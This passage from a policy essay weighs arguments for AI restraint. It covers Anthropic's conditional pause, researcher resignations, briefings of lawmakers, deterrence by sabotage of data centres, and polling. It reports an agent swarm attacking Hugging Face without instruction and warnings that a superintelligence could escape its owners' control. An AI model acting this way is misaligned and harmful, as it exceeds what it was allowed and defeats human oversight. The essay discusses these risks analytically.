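Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might become less safe. This is, on its face, a moral argument for conditional restraint. If it is correct, an appeal to protect strangers gives the company no reason to pause alone, because pausing would not protect them. In the race between Alder and Birch, by contrast, one developer's restraint does lower the danger a little. A campaigner who wants a company to act first has to either dispute Anthropic's prediction or argue that creating such a danger is wrong whatever others do.

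The argument also suits a company that wants to keep its lead, and outsiders can't tell how much that mattered. Competition evidently changed the promise, but it is harder to say whether competition changed the company's conduct, since GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the company now offers only statements of intent, and complains that a company should disclose from the start when a promise depends on what others do. To make a conditional promise useful, a company would need to name the rivals the promise depends on, specify what they must do and explain how anyone would check.

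Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower AI progress and proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step; the others depend on rivals and governments.

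Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within a year a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Both reasons would concern someone worried about Anthropic's business as much as someone worried about strangers.

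He also explained why earlier calls for a pause had not persuaded him. He wrote that in 2023 nobody could say how developers would use the extra time, because the models were too weak for developers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Campaigners who ask a company for a delay should therefore be ready to say how its researchers would use the time.

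*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with Amodei within hours, but agreeing did not require them to give anything up. The evaluators who had begun work at Anthropic by November are better evidence that a company would accept limits. However, they only observe, and their presence does not show that Anthropic would give up any of its lead.

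Trent, a sceptical blogger, thinks the warnings are a form of marketing that will also protect Anthropic from competitors. Alexander replies that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. This is good evidence that the leaders believe what they say about the danger, but self-interest could still affect which limits they propose.

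Other critics share Amodei's fears but think he asks for too little. In November he again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", while saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that companies should pause as soon as possible. Lifland expects the necessary research to take many years, longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown among American companies would not be enough. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long the research will take, which neither moral nor prudential appeals would settle.

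### The refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic kept another limit when it refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In response, President Donald Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

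The company told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. It accepted a loss it could have avoided by giving in, which is stronger evidence of commitment than an essay, though it doesn't prove that the motive was moral. Executives may have expected the refusal to help them recruit researchers or win customers abroad.

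Anthropic dropped one limit because rivals would not match it, yet it still refuses to supply models for autonomous weapons, even though rivals might agree to and the Pentagon can turn to them. One possible explanation for this puzzling difference is that losing the government's business would hurt Anthropic less than a long pause in development, which could leave it behind its competitors. Another is that people feel more responsible for what a customer does with their product than for a general rise in danger to which several companies contribute. If the second explanation is right, campaigners may do better by asking a company to refuse a specific harmful use than by asking it to slow down.

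### Leaving or staying

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Trent reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. Both considered the danger extreme, but Hubinger was still running a team, so raising a researcher's estimate of the risk will not by itself determine whether they resign.

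Coxon's resignation drew attention, but its effect on anyone's decisions is hard to establish. Amodei published his first essay on pacing a few days later, which might suggest a response, but he gave other reasons and may have been working on the plan for weeks. Joe Benton's case shows how easily the order of events could mislead. He published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) in the week Coxon resigned, but he had left about two weeks earlier, and Coxon's example only persuaded him to explain his reasons sooner. He wrote that competition leads every company to invest too little in safety, and he was about to join METR, an organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems from outside.

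On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, made a moral appeal to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work" in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He confessed that he had long played down the danger, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue work he loved. By accusing himself first, he avoided some of the pushiness that weakens such appeals. Nobody has tested whether a confession works better than an accusation on this audience.

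There is also a moral case for staying. In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander criticises the view that the only ethical course is to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. He hopes for a global pause but wants a plan in case it fails. The most careful companies would then need to be ahead of the others and use their lead, perhaps only a few months, to make their most advanced systems safe. They would need good safety teams to do that well. Amodei likewise argues that the world is safer with Anthropic than without it.

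The dispute over whether safety researchers should resign from AI companies is partly about how much resignations would raise the chance of a pause and how much they would worsen the outcome of a race. Suppose a global pause has a 10 percent chance of happening and would end well 90 percent of the time, while a continued race would end well 50 percent of the time. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 54 percent. If many safety researchers resign and a race then ends well only 45 percent of the time, their resignations must raise the chance of a pause above 20 percent to improve the overall odds. If a race would still end well 49 percent of the time, because companies ignored the researchers anyway, a little over 12 percent is enough. Someone who wants researchers to leave should therefore offer evidence that resignations move governments or that safety teams have little influence.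 A researcher who thinks it is wrong to help build a dangerous system at all has reason to leave regardless of these odds.

Coxon and Benton left before Bengio wrote his letter, so their departures aren't evidence that it worked. The best evidence would be researchers who had planned to stay but changed their minds after reading it.

Bengio's confession is also relevant to researchers who stay at AI companies. They keep their salaries and interesting work, so they have a selfish reason to accept Alexander's argument, just as Bengio had one to believe that others would solve the problem in time. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but Alexander's plan works only if the careful companies use their lead to work on safety. A campaigner could reasonably ask researchers who rely on the argument to say in advance what they would do if their employer refused.

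## Making the case to governments

A government can bind every developer in its territory, so campaigners who fail to persuade a company may still get a law passed. They first have to interest legislators in AI, and then answer ministers who ask what rival countries would do in the meantime.

### Emails to American state legislators

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University tested how to get legislators' attention in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023). In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting legislators to a webinar about AI that December.

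The researchers randomly chose one of six versions for each office. Some versions told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control versions only described the think tank. Each type had one version with an economic and geopolitical frame and one with a social and ethical frame. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

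Schiff and Schiff then checked whether anyone had clicked on the material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control group, engagement was 34 percent higher among offices that received a story and 28 percent higher among those that received expert information. In an article for the London School of Economics, they put the figure for stories at 30 percent. These are relative increases, so if 10 percent of the control group had engaged, a 34 percent increase would bring the figure to 13.4 percent.

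Neither the moral nor the economic frame worked better in either party, so campaigners evidently don't need to present a moral concern as an economic one to get a legislator to read about it.

The experiment measured legislators' interest in AI policy, whether they wanted more restraint or less. A story about competition with China is not a prudential argument for restraint, because a legislator could read it and decide to spend more on AI or to repeal rules that slow companies down.

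Engagement is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. An aide may have clicked the link, and voting for a testing law may anger donors or party leaders.

Offices engaged more in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. A campaigner with little time might therefore start with a well-staffed legislature that has not yet passed such laws. However, Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the fewest resources need the information most.

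### Briefings in the British Parliament

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has tried to get politicians to commit themselves in public. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, describes 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026 in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and the other 14 were for staff only. About 42 percent of the sample were in the House of Commons, 35 percent were in the House of Lords, and most of the rest were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

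ControlAI asked these politicians to support a short statement. It first cites Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies, who have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It then contrasts specialised AI, which helps science, growth and public services, with superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security". It ends with a call for Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

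Most of these reasons are prudential for a British politician, since they concern the country's security and prosperity. Extinction can support either a prudential or a moral argument. The statement does not say that building superintelligence would wrong anyone, and the closest it comes to a purely moral reason is the reminder that the government made a promise.

More than 100 parliamentarians had supported the statement by February 2026. When ControlAI first showed it to staff and MPs, they advised dropping the word "extinction" because they thought nobody would sign a statement containing it. ControlAI kept the word because the experts had used it.

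The signatures show that the advisers were wrong, even without a comparison group, but they don't show that the word helped. A statement about "serious risks" might have attracted 150 supporters, or it might have been so bland that nobody signed.

It is also hard to tell how often a briefing worked. In an earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), García Martínez reported that one in three lawmakers had agreed to support the campaign. Dividing the later 100 supporters by the 126 briefings gives a rate of about four in five, but some supporters may have heard about the campaign from colleagues or met other members of the group. Politicians who accepted a meeting may also have been more worried about AI than those who ignored the invitation.

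According to García Martínez, winning the first ten supporters was the hardest part. Once there were 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and more constituents wrote to their MPs. Later supporters may have found the argument convincing, or may have felt safer signing once they saw familiar names on the list. García Martínez adds that deepfakes and the speed of AI progress were making politicians more concerned anyway.

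Experiments can test whether briefings change legislators' positions. According to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 bills in a Southern US state, met about 75 legislators, and briefed each one on four bills chosen at random. He could then compare legislators' positions on the bills he had explained with their positions on the bills he had not.

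ControlAI could have chosen at random, before each meeting, whether to bring a statement that mentioned extinction or one that did not. But 126 meetings would have been a small sample for comparing the two. If a third of the politicians had signed one version and half had signed the other, the difference would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

García Martínez, a campaigner, found that 80 to 85 percent of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and that many were surprised to learn that engineers don't program models to deceive people. One politician interrupted a briefing to ask what a single parliamentarian could do, and ControlAI now brings up practical steps earlier. Because parliamentarians are polite to everybody, García Martínez judges a meeting less by their compliments than by whether they sign, introduce a colleague or offer to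 host an event.

ControlAI refuses to change its message to please a political party. García Martínez warns campaigners not to "make arguments others can't repeat", because lawmakers will notice when the message differs between audiences and stop trusting the campaigner. It would also be dishonest to tell a Conservative that limits will help Britain win the AI race and then tell a Labour MP that they will end it.

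The rule still allows an advocate to choose an argument to suit the listener. García Martínez picks examples for each person, and reports that a politician's background, such as training in computer science or work on environmental problems, affects a meeting more than party does. Similarly, Reinero and colleagues found that party is a poor guide to people's moral values.

The supporters signed a call for binding regulation. ControlAI increasingly argued for a prohibition on superintelligence as its relationships with them developed. Some of the hundred now support a prohibition too, but signing the statement does not commit anyone to one.

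### The objection that limits help China

Parliamentarians asked García Martínez about China, and anyone who proposes limits in Washington will face the question sooner. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced more than $53 billion of investment and a plan to reach superintelligence.

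A minister who thinks restraint would leave the country defenceless has a prudential argument against it, and replying that restraint is right will not answer that argument. The minister may also have a moral reason to race, if an authoritarian state would use the technology to oppress people.

The strength of the objection depends on the limit. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and a new law requires a month of tests before each release. If the American companies work on their next model while testers examine the last one, their lead in released models falls to six months and stays there. A three-year ban on American companies alone would last several times as long as their lead and would erase it. A treaty that also bound China would give it an advantage only if it cheated.

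China's intentions matter too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Wu's plan is some evidence against this, although it shows a company's investments rather than the government's strategy. If Rendall and colleagues are right, an American sprint could provoke China into racing. But a country that isn't racing now could also start when its rival slows down. The objection is strongest when the leader would pause and the laggard would try to catch up, as happens in some versions of Roussel and colleagues' model.

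Some people who fear losing control of AI also want the United States to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that if America had a healthy lead, it could use part of that lead for safety when the danger was greatest. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes both that China would not go to war to prevent an American monopoly and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. Scott Alexander's argument for staying at a careful AI company has the same weakness.

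### Deterrence through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives governments a reason for restraint that does not depend on trusting China. A country that builds a superintelligence endangers every other country if it loses control of the system, and can dominate them if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.

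To sabotage an AI project, a rival state could first spy on the developers' messages, then use hackers or bribed employees to quietly corrupt the training data. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. Burying the data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

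Describing this threat to a government is a prudential argument, and making the threat changes the government's incentives. In the race between Alder and Birch, a developer that raced alone could expect $90 billion of the prize, compared with $50 billion if both held back. The lone racer could expect only $45 billion if sabotage had an even chance of leaving it with nothing. Holding back would then be the better choice, even for a developer that did not fear catastrophe.

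Hendrycks and colleagues recommend only limited restraint. They want governments to give up any attempt to dominate the world through AI, but to keep competing in chips, drones and economic uses. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the same dangerous abilities that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. But they also criticise people who oppose all requirements on AI companies, including tests for the ability to make weapons. Supporters of a testing law can therefore cite them, as can opponents of a pause.

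Deterrence might not work for long. *Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence could slow AI development but probably not stop it permanently, and that it risks military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers, the threat would depend on missiles. Governments would also need to agree on which projects were dangerous enough to attack. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong, so a government could attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

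The policy also faces a moral objection, because it would prevent a catastrophe by threatening attacks that could kill a data centre's staff and start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres far from cities, which would protect nearby residents but not the staff.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman wrote for governments that already want to race to superintelligence. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that anyone who believes these things should fear racing.

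A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might attack first. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power's army could also threaten its owner if it escaped control. If the owner kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.

The danger of a coup should interest American politicians in particular. Advocates of a race say it would protect liberal democracy from China, so the possibility that victory would end democracy at home undermines their moral case. That possibility also gives members of Congress a selfish reason to hesitate, because they might be among the first to lose power.

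Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual way, swaps the last two numbers, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.) With these payoffs, a country does better on average by holding back if the chance that its rival will too is above one in nine. Inspections could therefore provide enough confidence even if they were far from certain to catch a cheat. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3, the chance would have to be above one in two.

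Their paper also gives an example in which racing is prudent. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would either escape or give China dominance. A government that considered these outcomes equally bad would go ahead. An agreement that lowered the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 percent would reverse the decision, even if the government cared no more about the rest of humanity than before.

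A moral argument could reverse it too. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb, said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Someone who shared this view would consider Chinese dominance less bad than extinction, and might hold back even without an agreement. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Compton thought a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere was the most anyone should accept. They contrast this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate risks above 10 percent.

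Katzke and Futerman's argument can convince only people who share its assumptions. An official who expects AI to bring gradual economic and military gains has no reason to think that China would start a war over an American lead, or that the leading system could overpower its owner. That official might still want to stay ahead and would need a different argument for restraint, such as one based on the risk of accidents or attacks by criminals.

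Any agreement would also need inspections, and governments dislike inspections that reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty covering all AI to fail, because inspectors could hardly tell military systems from civilian ones. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because no economy yet depends on superintelligence and they expect it to require the largest data centres. Governments could keep military AI in separate buildings so that inspectors would not see it. This plan would be much harder to carry out if developers learned to train the most powerful systems in small or scattered data centres.

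### Criticism of security framing

Hendrycks and colleagues think national security is the most effective way to look at AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that this framing creates a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Once politicians equate AI leadership with national security, they treat a question with several reasonable answers, such as how thoroughly to test a model, as a matter of national survival.

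AI companies have found this framing useful. When the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI urged it to make strengthening national security a goal of the plan. Amazon told the government that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve the country's economic and security interests.

Campaigners for limits can accidentally strengthen the case for racing to build AI. A senator who hears that AI is as important as the atomic bomb may conclude that America should build it first. A narrower claim is harder to use this way. If a campaigner says that a new model might help criminals shut down hospitals, and that a month of tests would show whether it can, the senator has a security reason to support testing no matter which country is ahead.

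Framing AI as a security issue can also mean fewer people take part in the debate. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to encourage secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to discuss the risks. It is harder for citizens to judge a claim based on secret intelligence about a rival's data centres than to judge whether a company should be allowed to endanger strangers.

None of these critics has shown by experiment that security language makes legislators less willing to support limits. Schiff and Schiff's geopolitical emails attracted as much interest as the ethical ones, but clicks do not measure what legislators wanted to do afterwards.

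### Burnham and Trump in late 2026

The leaders of Britain and the United States described their countries' interests in nearly opposite ways in autumn 2026. At the United Nations General Assembly, President Donald Trump said he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence". Hours later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could help draw up global standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

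Burnham went further on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the government's AI Security Institute had told him in a letter the day before that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend.

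Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would have four parts:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and quickly report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

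The proposal uses absolute language but leaves a lot to negotiate. It sets no limit on how capable a system may become or how fast companies may develop it, and "control" could mean anything from a person approving each action to an emergency switch.

Burnham and Trump gave several reasons for their positions:

| Reason | Kind of argument | Related policy |
|---|---|---|
| Burnham: AI that improves itself may escape human control | Prudential and moral | The proposed compact and an offer to evaluate companies' models |
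| Burnham: elected governments serving the public should shape AI's future | Moral | A new Cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham in the chair |
| Burnham: a recent cyberattack on the welfare department shows the danger at home | Prudential | A review of government cyber defences and a bill with tougher fines |
| Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" | Prudential, against limits | Removing regulatory barriers and resisting global limits |

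The table pairs reasons with policies, but some of the policies came before the reasons. Britain's latest Budget had already put £500 million towards cyber defence, testing advanced AI and protecting public services. The Trump administration had already declared that it wanted "global AI dominance". Leaders also use speeches to justify decisions they made for other reasons.

Burnham's most binding measures address the prudential concern that affects Britain most directly. The cyber security bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. He also asked AI companies to be open about risks and offered them the institute's help, but these requests were voluntary. Six days later his business secretary rejected compulsory tests because Britain would be regulating alone. Burnham's government was therefore practising conditional restraint, while the parliamentarians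 who signed ControlAI's statement had asked for binding domestic rules.

ControlAI cannot easily claim credit for Burnham's warning either. García Martínez had briefed the prime minister's office, but Burnham said his view came from talks with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies.

Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that September that America was leading China and everyone else "and will continue to do so". According to the newspaper report they cite, he also said that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI. This accepts that AI may need reining in, but would leave the job to one person's judgement instead of a law or treaty. Other countries could not rely on such restraint, because it might end when the president left office or changed his mind.

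The two leaders also have different things to lose. American and Chinese companies lead the development of AI, so Britain would lose less from a global limit than the United States or China would. Trump had given no sign that he would put Britain's safety ahead of beating China.

A campaigner trying to persuade Trump could accept that whoever wins AI wins, but question who the winner would be. Rendall and colleagues argue that it might be China, or the superintelligence itself. Burnham's warning about AI that improves itself supports the same argument, since a country would not win by building a system it could not control.

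## Making the case to the public

A president or prime minister who doubts that AI needs limits may still accept them if enough voters want them. In the United States most voters already say they want limits, so the harder task for campaigners there is getting voters to act on that view.

### American opinion in late 2026

In late September 2026, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, according to a poll of 2,140 people by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" (76 versus 54 percent), but the parties agreed on some remedies. About eight in ten adults said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers. The parties disagreed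 more about the environment and about competition with other countries, so a campaigner who wants support from both might leave those subjects out.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival and that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Respondents worried even more about people using AI to harm one another. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two-thirds wanted more regulation in October, six points more than in December 2025. They most trusted independent experts from outside government and industry to regulate AI, which helps anyone proposing a law that would have such experts test new models.

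People can worry about extinction without expecting it, and can do either without making AI a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Although 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction but did not name AI, and about 2 percent expected it and did. So about one in 14 of those who expected extinction named AI, compared with about one in 18 of all other voters, a difference small enough that rounding could account for it. Persuading more people that AI might kill everyone would therefore not necessarily have won a campaigner many committed supporters. The poll came before a summer of alarming news about AI, and Navigator Research found in October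 that Americans increasingly wanted politicians to make AI a priority, though still behind inflation and the economy.

Fear of extinction has also become more partisan. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity. By 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives did, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Yet 61 percent of Republicans told Navigator Research that they wanted more regulation, so many people evidently support limits on AI without fearing extinction.

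### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, made 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies in June 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results:

| Voters' choice | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
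| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |

Forcing people to choose prevents them from approving of everything, but the pollster still chooses how to word each option. Here the option of mandatory standards mentioned two dangers it would address, AI that creates bioweapons and AI that evades human control. The option of no regulation put all the responsibility on users. Few people would want that, so part of the 70-point gap may come from the wording. A pollster who opposed regulation could have asked people to choose between government permits and American innovation.

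In the institute's questions about data centres, support for a ban depended on the alternative. Asked to choose between banning a local data centre and letting a company build it without any AI-specific rules, 57 percent of voters chose the ban. Only 38 percent chose the identically worded ban when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. A campaigner who quoted the 57 percent as opposition to data centres would be counting many people who objected only to unregulated ones.

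CBS News, which has no policy to promote, similarly found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it (*Will AI harm humans?*).

Support for a testing law is harder to measure. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found support ranging from 59 to 78 percent. Support was lowest for national security tests of the most capable models, which are close to what a testing law would require. That 59 percent is still a majority, but it is well below the 86 percent who supported independent standards in Quinnipiac's poll. A campaigner who quotes only the 86 percent figure may mislead a legislator about how voters would react to an actual bill.

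### Safety, innovation and people's own jobs

Opinion polls usually ask about one policy at a time, but a real law combines several features that people may like or dislike. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, which shows people pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers measured how much each feature mattered by counting how often people picked proposals that had it.

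A survey experiment in December 2025 covered 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Their preferences for government over company authority and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong. The preference for safety is much smaller than the gaps in the AI Policy Institute's poll, but every proposal in this experiment was a form of regulation, and participants first read a balanced account of AI's risks and benefits.

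The results are less encouraging for a treaty between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and people in China preferred national ones. China was also the only country where the preference for safety could have been due to chance.

Survey respondents may prefer safer AI for selfish or unselfish reasons, since it protects both them and everyone else. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who expected AI to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly, which suggests some self-interest. But support for regulation was about the same across occupations, even though some are much more exposed to AI than others.

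Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, tested whether people want regulation to protect their own jobs. Participants read about how technology would affect routine work, how it would affect white-collar work, or something unrelated. The researchers expected news about jobs to increase support for regulation, especially among people who did the kind of work described. The news had only a modest effect on average, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly and as predicted, perhaps because they could see more clearly how it applied to them. A warning about jobs may therefore work better as a prudential argument with programmers than with the general public.

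Many people who worry about AI's effect on jobs do not fear for their own. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* reports a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026 in which 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities in general, while 30 percent feared that it would make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21 percent a year earlier.

### A test of eighteen messages

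Campaigners who want the public to demand stronger rules must choose which danger to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative.

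The researchers used maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. This avoids a common problem with ratings, where people give almost everything a high mark.

The simplest way to turn such choices into a score is to subtract the times people picked a message as worst from the times they picked it as best, then divide by the times it appeared. In this survey each message would have appeared about 3,540 times. If people picked one as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times, it would score 700 ÷ 3,540, or about 0.20. A message picked as best and worst equally often would score zero.

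Scores of this kind are only relative. Every question produces one best message and one worst, so some messages must score below zero even if all of them are persuasive. One of the 18 would have come last even if each had led half the audience to sign a petition, and the top message might not have led anyone to sign.

Jobs ranked first among the themes, followed by children and then weapons. The three messages about children did about equally well. Existential risk had the lowest average. Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as the worst theme across all demographic groups, but in their detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

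A single badly chosen message can lower a whole theme's average score. One of the messages about mental health read "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People disliked it so much that it accounted for the theme's low average. The other two together scored about zero. With only three messages on each theme, the test measured reactions to those messages more than to mental health or inequality as subjects.

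Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why messages about extinction fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and they pay more attention to information they can relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this explains reactions to AI. They also note that experts' public warnings about extinction did little to increase internet searches for "AI regulation", but those searches increased in August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

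### Concrete is not the same as self-interested

Because jobs beat extinction, a campaigner might conclude that the public responds to self-interest. The themes differed in other ways too, as a rough classification shows:

| Theme | Place | Who would suffer | How familiar the harm was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | First | Workers, perhaps including the reader | Very familiar, since most adults know someone who has lost a job |
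| Children | Second | Children, perhaps including the reader's own | Familiar from news reports and from worries about social media |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Third | Anyone, including the reader | Familiar from history, though not as a result of AI |
| Inequality | Fourth or fifth | Poorer people, perhaps including the reader | Familiar, but hard to picture as a single event |
| Mental health | Fourth or fifth | People who rely on chatbots | Fairly familiar |
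| Existential risk | Last | Everyone, including the reader | Familiar mainly from films |

Self-interest does not explain this order well. Extinction would kill readers, which is worse than losing a job, yet messages about it came last. Messages about children came second among people without children. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about both jobs and children, although most of them have probably retired. They may have been thinking of their children and grandchildren.

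The order more closely matches how concrete each harm is. But both moral and prudential arguments can be concrete or vague. "A company replaced 200 call-centre workers with software and gave them a week's notice" is concrete, and for most readers it is a reason to care about other people. "Advanced AI may reduce your long-term security" appeals to the reader's own interest but is too vague for most people to remember. The test cannot prove that concreteness was responsible either, because people may have thought that job losses were more likely or would come sooner. To find out whether self-interest matters, a researcher would have to describe the same harm in every message and change only who suffers it.

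The researchers also did not measure what anyone did. Their respondents compared messages on a screen and never received a petition to sign. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. Prudential arguments may share this weakness. Someone who fears for their own job can look for a safer one, which is likely to help them more than writing to a legislator. There is no similar private solution for a worry about other people's children.

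A message about jobs may also lead people to demand a different law, because a test for dangerous abilities would not stop an employer from replacing its staff with a model that had passed. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) found that 76 percent of American voters wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI, and about 80 percent wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. Of these two measures, only liability would give AI companies a reason to test their models.

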